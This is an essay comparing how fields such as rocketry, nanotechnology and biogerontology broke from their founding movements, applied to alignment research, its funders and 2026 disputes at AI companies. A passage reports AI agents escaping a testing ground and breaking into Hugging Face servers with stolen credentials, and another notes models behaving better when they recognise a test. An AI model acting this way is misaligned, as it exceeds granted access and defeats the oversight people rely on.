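We can date most of the older breaks, at least roughly, by a by-law, a new name or a published attack. Alignment research has no such marker, but we can still compare what its movements supplied with what has changed since about 2016. The ecology row covers only the Ecological Society of America, because conservation biology never left the movement whose values it shares. A question mark means the evidence is thin.

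| Field | What the movement supplied | How the field broke away | Who paid afterwards | Research agenda | Recruitment | Credibility | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocketry | Ideas, early members, first test stands | New names from 1934, then military contracts | Armies, later space agencies | From small flights to engines and weapons | Engineers replaced writers | Rose with engineers, then with governments | Went quiet, then returned; settlement did not |
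| Ecology | A shared interest in wild land | By-law against lobbying, 1945 | Universities, as before (?) | Little change (?) | Grew, but not because of the by-law | No visible change (?) | Saving land moved to a separate body |
| Human genetics | A chair, a journal, money, statistical methods | New work first, new names later; incomplete in the US | Universities and medical funders (?) | From improving populations to treating disease | More medical and biological trainees (?) | Recovered after 1945, for several reasons | Shrank, for the better |
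| Cybernetics (as AI left it) | Feedback, neural networks, meetings | New name, 1955 | US military agencies | From feedback to symbols and programs | Computer science graduates | High within computing | Grew |
| Nanotechnology | The famous word, publicity, a vision | Definition by size, then open attacks | US government | Mostly chemistry and materials | Scientists already in other fields | High with funders, less secure with the public | Large in speeches, modest in budgets |
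| Longevity science | Publicity and a repair programme (role disputed) | Public statements against quacks and de Grey | US government, later rich investors | Genetics, then the hallmarks of ageing | More mainstream biologists (?) | Rose before the quarrel with de Grey | Officially healthspan; rejuvenation is returning |
| Alignment research | Ideas, forums, recruits, most of the early money | No formal break; outsiders joined | AI companies, governments and still effective altruist donors | From ideal agents to tests on real models | Many more applicants, often by the old routes (?) | Up with conferences and governments | Little change |

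Recruitment has some of the weakest evidence, because societies kept lists of members but seldom asked people why they had joined.

### Money often came first

Separation does not seem to reliably bring credibility and money. There is no sign that the American Rocket Society found a patron soon after 1934, or that ecologists, who gave up lobbying, gained more trust than conservation biologists, who kept advocating.

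The best cases in favour of separation are artificial intelligence and biogerontology. AI's new name helped John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky win over a laboratory director, and decades of denouncing quacks helped make the study of ageing respectable. But AI also had new money from ARPA, and biogerontology also had a government institute that a lobbyist had fought for.

In nanotechnology the order was closer to the reverse. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) draws on 16 interviews, 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, and a large number of hearings and newspaper stories. It found that scientists seeking federal money in the late 1990s borrowed Drexler's language. One physicist recalled "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler" by researchers themselves. In November 2000, ten months after President Clinton announced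 the federal nanotechnology programme, a Stanford biophysicist told *Science* that researchers needed to divorce themselves "from the lunatic fringe".

Richard Smalley had already criticised Drexler's vision in testimony to Congress in 1999, before the announcement. But most of the open attacks came after it, when scientists had a large programme to protect and Bill Joy's article had frightened the public. The funding also had a separate cause. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that Congress was doubling the medical research budget while support for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated, and that nanotechnology was a way to get politicians excited about those subjects again.

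Breaking with the movement can still help a field get funding. Officials who can't check a technical claim judge it partly by whom its supporters associate with, so an embarrassing ally can cost the field money. But dropping the ally helps only if some funder already has a reason to pay for the work and the ally was the main thing deterring that funder.

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology stayed with their movements and had a harder time. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) found that both fields had grown unusually slowly. Their advocates sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the neighbouring sciences. Cryobiologists and chemists, whose help they needed, responded by shutting them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have grown slowly simply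 because what they proposed was so hard to do.

A later comparison suggests the same conclusion and has the same difficulty. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment examined ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology. For each year of a field's history, they recorded which of 29 conditions held, such as the existence of a prototype or a prestigious advocate. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and experts without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. Eight of the ten had become self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. Atomically precise manufacturing and de Grey's SENS had not, and they differed from the others most obviously in facing opposition from mainstream scientists and lacking prototypes.

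Those two conditions are hard to separate, since scientists are more likely to oppose an idea when nobody can show them a working example. A prestigious advocate did not seem necessary. A prototype would probably do more for a field's credibility than a new name would.

A field can also grow without separating from the movement that incubated it. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million to build up American geriatrics, the medical care of old people. The grants paid for training, research and new centres, and Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without them.

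### Results that a funder can recognise

New funders shifted the work of most of these fields, usually toward results the funders could assess. Rocketry is the clearest example. The German Army wanted measurements of thrust, and the US Army Air Corps wanted propellants it could store. Alignment researchers turned from proofs about idealised agents to experiments on real models as donors came to prefer such experiments.

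This happens even when nobody intends to redirect the field. A grant committee has to compare applications and decide which projects to renew, so it tends to favour work that produces something visible before the grant runs out. After a few rounds, the people doing that work have the laboratories and the students.

A field risks letting the visible result replace the goal. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers often use benchmarks (standard tests) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as stand-ins for the values they want a system to have. Critics call this "safetywashing". But a field with no agreed tests has a different problem, because its members have to rely on reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the alignment community relies heavily on trust, and proposes a code that would require researchers to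 share materials publicly and disclose their red-teaming, so that outsiders could challenge their claims.

Early AI is an exception. ARPA gave the field's founders a lot of money through one sympathetic official, and they could largely follow their own taste. A patron who trusts the researchers can protect work that no committee would choose, though whether that is good depends on the researchers.

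Agencies had to choose between individual nanotechnology proposals, even though the field looks like another exception because its official definition was too broad for anyone to judge the field as a whole. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that it was nice to have something "so broad that failure is not an option". Chemists and physicists could write good proposals by the ordinary standards of their disciplines, but no discipline's standards supported a proposal for a nanofactory.

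An agenda can also appear to change when people have only changed what they call their work. Stine Grodal followed five communities in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials, whom Grodal regards as the field's core, at first welcomed a broad definition because it brought in resources. The resources then attracted scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers who claimed to belong to the field, and the core groups tried to narrow the definition again. Many of the newcomers had little attachment to the name, and in the early 2000s most researchers working at the nanoscale still thought of themselves as physicists or chemists. Some of the growth in AI safety papers may also come from researchers renaming their work.

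Safety research has recently gained investors as well as donors. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. Investors expect a return, so these companies will probably move towards problems that customers know they have, such as attacks on their AI systems. Customers are less likely to pay for research on whether a future system would accept being switched off.

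### Patrons who need the same machine

A field may keep its ambition when a patron wants the same goal. Conservation biology fits this pattern, since Congress had made the survival of species a legal duty. So does the return of rejuvenation as a goal, since rich donors want it for themselves. American eugenics, an uglier example, lasted longest where wealthy trustees and foundations still believed in it.

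Rocketry doesn't fit this pattern. The armies that paid for large rockets didn't want to visit the Moon, but they needed the same machine as the people who did. Nanotechnology's funders didn't need the assembler that the field's early advocates wanted to build.

The space colony movement makes it easier to judge whether enthusiasts can also steer a military patron. It is one of the two subjects of W. Patrick McCray's book *The Visioneers* (2013). McCray uses the word "visioneer" for someone who imagines a radically different future, does detailed engineering studies of it, and builds a network of supporters. His main examples are Drexler and Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who designed orbiting cities for thousands of people. In McCray's account, both were reacting against *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that predicted collapse if populations and economies kept growing.

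O'Neill's followers founded the L5 Society, named after a point where a colony could keep a stable position relative to the Earth and Moon. It had 4,000 members by 1981, and Drexler served on its board. *Premature Prophets*, Reason's review of McCray's book, describes how the movement looked for patrons. O'Neill began to talk less about living in space and more about factories and solar power stations, which could send energy to an America worried about oil. NASA paid for some studies. In the 1980s many L5 members came to support military activity in space, hoping it would open the frontier as army forts had helped to open the American West.

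The enthusiasts wanted a city in orbit, but the military was interested in lasers, which did not need one. The enthusiasts did not get their city. This case suggests that enthusiasts can use a military patron only as far as their needs overlap, though one failure can't prove that Bainbridge was wrong about the 1930s.

Turney (2013), in *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, doubts that visioneers are a distinct kind of person. Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of computer interfaces whom McCray also mentions, would seem to qualify, yet people now use almost all of his ideas every day. Turney's objection is a good one, since being a visioneer evidently doesn't determine whether the vision succeeds. Companies could sell computers that were easier to use long before anyone had built everything Engelbart imagined, but a partly built space colony would be of little use.

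A large number of small donors can take the place of a government or a billionaire as patron. Muehlhauser thinks neoliberalism, the movement for freer markets, did so well largely because businesses and rich people stood to gain from its policies. American environmentalism often hindered business and still grew, mainly through small donors. The National Audubon Society went from 32,000 members in 1960 to 400,000 in 1985. Such donors can sustain work toward a goal that earns nobody money, provided they can understand the goal and care about it.

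Alignment research has patrons of both kinds. AI companies need models that follow instructions, which only partly overlaps with the field's goal, while effective altruist donors want the goal itself. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of mainly philanthropic funders, estimates that Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and that all the other funders it lists spent about $150 million. For 2026 it expects $1 billion from Coefficient and nearly $800 million from the others, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

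Coefficient's share would therefore fall from roughly 70% to a little over half, still a large share for one foundation. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* can't be right that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, because it itemises only about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, less than Coefficient alone gave in 2025. By Snodin and Kinniment's definition, alignment research is self-sustaining only if one counts research that companies and governments pay for, and they might not pay for the same research as foundations do.

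### Joining for the job

People who joined these fields later were more likely than the founders to come for a career, but the break with the movement was seldom the reason, since conservation biology changed in the same way without one. A field with no jobs attracts only people willing to work for nothing or risk their prospects. Once it has jobs, it also attracts people who want one, whether or not it has broken with the movement.

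A field's membership can also change before there are careers to attract people, as it did in rocketry. According to AIAA, the successor of the American Rocket Society, most of the science fiction writers had left by the time the society took that name in 1934. The engineers who replaced them must have come mainly because building rockets was interesting. The society's switch from promoting space travel to building rockets probably did more to attract them than the new name.

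The people who joined for professional reasons came later and in far greater numbers. When the society hired its first permanent employee, around the end of the Second World War, it had 237 paying members. It grew from 3,500 members in 1956 to 20,500 in 1962, a period that included Sputnik and the start of the American Moon landing programme.

In 1950, sixteen years after the Rocket Society's founders had stopped advertising its interest in spaceflight, British enthusiasts invited the society to an international congress on the subject. It had largely ignored spaceflight for close to a decade. Some members wanted to take it up again, but more conservative ones did not want to give it much attention. Those who thought the society was doing too little formed the American Astronautical Society. The Rocket Society then reconsidered and published a proposal to study the uses of a satellite. AIAA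 believes this proposal helped persuade President Eisenhower to launch satellites.

Nanotechnology is a mixed case. Money clearly attracted many of the newcomers, but Grodal and Granqvist (2014), in *Great Expectations*, found that people's emotional responses to what others said about the field also played an important part in whether they joined. The same person can be drawn by both excitement and grants.

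In alignment research the two motives are even harder to tell apart. Effective altruist donors pay many of the salaries, so a person who acts on her convictions may also get a good job. To find out which motive mattered more, one would have to see what such people did if the money went elsewhere.

### Questions that come back

Researchers have returned to several of the questions these fields dropped. AI researchers took up neural networks again. Wiener's worry about giving a machine the wrong purpose became the subject of alignment research, and chemists in Ottawa are now positioning reactive molecules much as Drexler proposed.

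Better computers and microscopes revived some of these questions. Researchers were not necessarily wrong to set a question aside because they could make no progress on it. Dropping a question because it has become embarrassing is more worrying, since nobody may notice when it becomes possible to answer.

Outsiders may also take up a question that a profession neglects, as happened with medical ethics in the United States, according to Muehlhauser. The country's leading medical association left ethics to each doctor's conscience, and in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. By then organ transplants and scandals over research on patients had made the questions urgent. Foundations and other early funders gave perhaps $10 million to $20 million, and theologians and philosophers began to work on these questions full time, calling themselves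 bioethicists. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course. Many doctors were annoyed that people from outside medicine had become the authorities on how doctors should behave.

Nanotechnology's scientists had a similar experience, partly because they had kept Drexler's term, "nanotechnology". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. In April 2003 a congressional committee invited Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute and the futurist Ray Kurzweil to testify about the risks. But no futurists attended a large government workshop on the same subject that December. Its report contained little about self-copying machines and much more about whether nanoparticles might be harmful.

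Sometimes a topic only seems to have vanished because its name has changed. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that lines of research are absorbed into others more often than they end. It records no separate event in reward modelling after 2017, yet researchers have published steadily on the topic as part of RLHF.

This comparison is biased because people notice the questions that returned. Nobody has revived Fedorov's plan to gather the scattered particles of the dead, and physiologists did not go back to reading character from the shape of the skull. A dropped question has little chance of returning if it rested on a false premise, or if nobody outside the field has a reason to care about it. Some questions should not return. Geneticists can now influence inheritance far more than Galton could, but that does not justify letting officials decide who may have children.

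### Few cases, and the same ones each time

Seven cases are too few for counts to mean much, and all of them are well known. The other comparisons add less than they seem to. Muehlhauser chose fields partly because they resembled research on AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in 2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. Snodin warns that he and Kinniment probably thought of their two unsuccessful fields because of their own contact with effective altruists, rationalists and futurists. Drexler's programme appears in both studies and in McCray's book, so their agreement that it had trouble with mainstream scientists is evidence from only one case.

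Some of these fields may also never have had an incubating movement to leave. Transhumanists did not found biogerontology, and if de Grey was only a vocal outsider, the biologists who denounced him were defending a boundary that already existed. Drexler's role in nanotechnology is similarly disputable. Muehlhauser calls him the creator of the field, which is true of molecular nanotechnology but not of the laboratory work that got most of the money. A field could have lost little by separating from a movement that had contributed little to it.

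The hardest part of comparing the cases is separating the effects of the break from those of other large changes around the same time. Rocketry's break came close to a world war, AI's to the digital computer, nanotechnology's to a new federal budget, and alignment research's to ChatGPT. Ecology is the closest to an isolated case, since the vote of 1945 brought no new patron and followed no great discovery. It is also the field that changed least, which suggests that money and discoveries caused most of the change in the others. But ecology may also have changed little because the ecologists' rule was mild and they had depended very little on preservationists.

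## The argument over whether alignment research should separate

Ecologists settled their argument about advocacy with a postal vote. Alignment researchers have no organization that could hold one, so anyone who wants the field to leave the movements it grew out of, or to stay in them, has to persuade researchers, donors and employers one at a time.

### A movement of its own

William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, argued in 2023 that AI safety had become big enough to have its own movement. Effective altruists who work on global health or farm animals joined causes that already had their own charities, conferences and donors. By one rough estimate, effective altruists gave about $400 million to global health in 2021, less than 1% of all international aid for health. AI safety developed largely among effective altruists and rationalists, so it is much harder to distinguish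 the field from the movement.

MacAskill was mainly trying to protect effective altruism. He feared that AI would come to dominate a movement that was supposed to ask how to do the most good, which would be a serious loss if AI progress slowed or the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong. He had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk of extinction. Organisers of local groups are tempted to steer people towards AI because new AI safety researchers are easier to count than members who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

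That should also worry researchers in the field, because if groups favour recruits who already think AI is likely to kill everyone, the recruits' agreement is poor evidence that it will.

The closest precedent is the Ecologists' Union, which became The Nature Conservancy and flourished outside the Ecological Society. But The Nature Conservancy found new donors, while a new AI safety movement would start with most of the same donors as before. Researchers would also still belong to a movement, and they might feel even more pressure to agree about the danger of AI, because nobody from global health would be at the meetings to question it.

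### Growing inside machine learning

Another proposal from within effective altruism is for AI safety to grow among machine-learning researchers while effective altruism grows in other causes. Supporters think the field has missed people who care about the risks of new technology but would never look for AI safety at an effective altruist conference.

Machine-learning researchers usually want a system to do well on average. Keivan Navaie argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers can't simply adopt that standard, because they have to show that a system won't do something terrible even when someone is trying to make it do so. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time would still misbehave a thousand times a day if it carried out a million tasks a day. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, so even a perfect score can overstate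 how well it behaves in use.

Navaie checked a pilot sample of ten alignment papers for stricter habits. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share that do cite one could be as high as 28%. Even so, the pilot gives little reason to think that alignment researchers already have high standards that machine learning would dilute.

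AI's move from cybernetics into computer science is a mixed precedent. It brought students and university posts, but for about forty years afterward AI researchers paid little attention to Norbert Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong purpose. Ignoring that warning would be harder now, because AI systems have become capable enough to be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

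### A broader field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* against treating AI safety as mainly a project to prevent human extinction. They think this view may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons and mislead the public about what the field does. It may also turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against useful safety measures.

They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, added papers linked to 11 influential ones, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383 papers. The most common concern was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The least common of their eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on superintelligence and on machines that resist correction.

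The researchers' results depend partly on how they searched for papers. One search term, "robust", brought in a lot of work on noisy data. They left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on extinction appears, and stopped collecting papers in November 2023. They acknowledge the missing forums and the early cut-off, and say that existential risk still deserves attention. Their review does show that many people work on AI safety for ordinary engineering reasons.

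In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. Work on bias and surveillance would then belong to the field as much as work on terrorism or loss of control. They also reject Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's view of AI safety as a continuation of older safety engineering, like the work that keeps aircraft from failing. They want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits. They care about the label because a field's boundaries affect who works together and which experts politicians consult.

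Judging projects on their merits is hard. A donor choosing between research on biased hiring software and research on systems that resist being switched off has to compare harm that people are suffering now with a catastrophe whose probability experts disagree about. Calling both projects "AI safety" doesn't make the comparison easier, though it might get the two groups of researchers talking to each other.

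Researchers who do meet still disagree about methods. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most of the field's evidence comes from automated tests, and they wanted to know why so few researchers study people directly. Nearly everyone agreed that such studies are valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less and to work across disciplines less often. They recruited participants mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics together. Its attendees are probably more open to other disciplines than most researchers, so the division in the wider field may be deeper.

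Defining nanotechnology by size left almost no funding for Eric Drexler's molecular machines, which shows the risk of a broad definition. Alignment researchers are better protected because some of their donors care specifically about catastrophe. Their position would be more like Drexler's if those donors lost interest and governments with a broader definition of the field became the main funders.

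### Influence now, aims later

Other effective altruists want to keep the ties. They have seen colleagues stop calling themselves effective altruists and say only that they work on AI safety. Some local groups have taken neutral names. Some introductory reading on the risks of AI covers copyright and faulty self-driving cars before catastrophe. One critic had met people who finished such a course without knowing that anyone worried about extinction.

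The organisations doing this hope to win respect with less contentious work, then use their influence to prevent a catastrophe. The critics fear that by then they will no longer want to. People who share this fear have described three ways it could happen:

1. *Waiting too long.* An organisation keeps its aim but never acts on it. There is always more influence to gain, and nobody can be sure that the critical moment has come until it has passed.
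2. *Changing by small steps.* In a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, someone offers Gandhi money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. Once he has taken one, he objects less to taking another. An organisation can change in the same way when it hires people for their connections. The culture shifts a little, some of the most committed staff leave, and the next shift is easier.
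3. *Following status.* People want the respect of those around them. Effective altruists respect someone who reduces the risk of extinction, but officials and technology executives mostly admire other things.

The person who drew up this list guessed that status was the most common cause, but nobody seems to have measured any of them.

The critics also value effective altruism's habit of comparing causes. A researcher who regularly has to explain why her AI project matters more than saving children from disease is more likely to notice if it doesn't.

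Supporters of separation usually answer that a researcher can work to prevent a catastrophe without mentioning effective altruism, and that many useful colleagues will never want to join the movement. The critics accept most of this, but they object when people disparage the movement, and they worry that people who never discuss their aims will gradually forget them.

The history of the American Rocket Society partly supports this answer, since the society returned to spaceflight in the 1950s, long after it had dropped "interplanetary" from its name. But alignment researchers have to keep choosing their aim in a way that rocket engineers did not. Better rocket engines brought spaceflight closer whatever the engineers had in mind, while work such as a better test for copyright infringement does not bring anyone closer to controlling a superintelligent machine.

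The American Eugenics Society is a less comfortable precedent. It took a new name in 1972 but said its interests had not changed. People who keep an aim but drop its label may mislead partners and recruits, who ought to know what they are helping with. Alignment researchers have much less reason to hide their aim, since preventing extinction is nothing to be ashamed of.

Staying tied to its movement would not guarantee that alignment research keeps its original aims either. Conservation biology never left its movement, but Michael Soulé still saw it turn into a career path.

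### The charge of eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the movements themselves. In 2024 they grouped seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism (an early, optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace much of AI safety's ancestry through these ideologies to the eugenics movement. They argue that the ideologies inherited the eugenicists' ideas about intelligence, along with a hope of creating minds better than any human's. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) summarises their argument and builds on it.

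Part of this ancestry is well documented. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began as a transhumanist organisation, and Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Other parts need more care, because Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose independently of transhumanists, and popular accounts of Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky present a resemblance as an influence.

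Even if we knew all of a field's origins, we could not judge its present research by them. Geneticists still use methods that Ronald Fisher developed with eugenicists' support, and Lionel Penrose used them to argue against eugenics. Likewise, whether a method can detect deception in a neural network doesn't depend on who first worried about deception. But knowing a field's origins can help readers decide where to look for mistakes. For example, Fisher's sympathy for eugenics may have made him more willing to use Henry Goddard's unreliable family studies.

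The comparison with genetics fails because the movements did different things. Eugenicists persuaded governments to sterilise people by force, and geneticists had to reject the aim of deciding who should have children. Alignment researchers are not responsible for anything comparable, and a person can want humanity to survive without believing that some people are superior to others. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, played down the dangers of AI for years and changed his mind when ChatGPT came out.

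Silva and Oduro separately tested a claim about present research by using language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro write that this neglect is "not an accident" and attribute it to the field's intellectual roots.

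Some of the gap comes from how they sorted the papers. They gave each paper one main subject and counted research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about race was unlikely to be classed as safety. They acknowledge this and call the definitions their main design decision. The same boundary also matters in practice, because most AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a company must add safeguards, have no threshold for discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere.

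Their figures also suggest that the field's roots are not the main explanation. They identified 254 papers focused on race, about 45% of them outside the three ethics conferences. That leaves roughly 114 of the 67,582 papers at the machine-learning and language conferences, or one in 600. Machine-learning researchers in general rarely write about race, and most of them have no connection with transhumanism. If machine learning as a whole has this gap, moving alignment research further into it will not close the gap. A better test of whether the roots matter would compare safety papers by people with and without ties to the movements.

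### When a company is the patron

A field that leaves its movement still needs funding. If alignment researchers lost effective altruist donors before other independent funders appeared, most would probably work for the companies whose products they study. Several disputes in the autumn of 2026 showed why that worries people.

On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced a resignation from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to the subject surged and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. People had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, key Anthropic staff publicly agreed, while still employed there, that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling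 with our lives'*.

A month later, in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He asked readers to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards disaster. He conceded that there were real reasons to stay, especially the information and resources that staff have and the public does not.

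Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he runs in Montreal, and along with his advice he told his readers that it needed people like them. LawZero is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

The next day OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

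The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three fear their dismissal has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

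Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and a person can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer. Companies also have legitimate secrets, including details that would help someone attack their systems. But OpenAI decided what was confidential, investigated whether its own staff had broken its rules, and chose the penalty.

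The cryobiologists' by-law against promoting cryonics raised the same worry about silence, because nobody can count the people who keep quiet for fear of a rule. But a cryobiologist could lose his membership and keep his laboratory, while a researcher fired by OpenAI loses her salary and her access to the models she was studying.

The German rocket enthusiasts faced a choice much like the one Bengio described. In 1932 Rudolf Nebel refused to work for the Army in secret, while Wernher von Braun accepted, and the Army then decided what von Braun's rockets were for. People who refuse today have better alternatives than Nebel did, with $200 million on offer. The patrons also differ. The Army did not share the enthusiasts' interest in other planets, whereas the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.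 Bengio replies that they have talked about the risk for years and done too little about it.

### The case for staying inside

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped. If they leave, less conscientious people may replace them, and if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm.

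Alignment researchers at AI companies have good reasons to stay. The companies have the most capable models before anyone else can use them, so staff can look for dangers that outsiders can't yet see. Staff can also change the product. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude and the constitution that describes it (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). An outsider could criticise that constitution but not write it. Carlsmith was speaking only for himself in the announcement, but he showed it to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

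The argument about replacements works best for one person deciding alone. If one researcher leaves, the company can hire the next applicant, who may be almost as good or may care much less about safety. If fifty leave together, it will struggle to replace them and the public will notice. Bengio was writing to the whole group, so the argument does not fully answer him. But the first few people to leave would give up their influence without knowing whether anyone would follow.

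The question of whether safety staff can steer a company from inside resembles the older question of whether the spaceflight enthusiasts steered the generals. The enthusiasts got their large rocket when the Army wanted one too. Safety staff can likewise expect support for making models follow instructions, but probably less for delaying a profitable release. Unlike the rocket builders, who had nobody to appeal to when the Army disagreed with them, safety staff can appeal to the public. Coxon's resignation showed that one employee can get the public's attention.

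Benton chose to work on outside checks and was about to join METR. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report dangerous incidents and near misses, and let independent assessors verify that they meet adequate safety standards. He thinks even holding progress at its present pace could help, but companies that jointly agreed to restrain themselves would currently risk prosecution or lawsuits under antitrust law.

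The National Institute on Aging funded biogerontologists, so they could study ageing without depending on the people who sold cures for it. A similar institute for AI could pay researchers' salaries, but it would not give them access to AI companies. Biologists could buy mice without asking a drug company, whereas METR needs a company's cooperation to examine what happens inside it. METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI brought it in, and Korbak says OpenAI then fired him over how he talked to METR.
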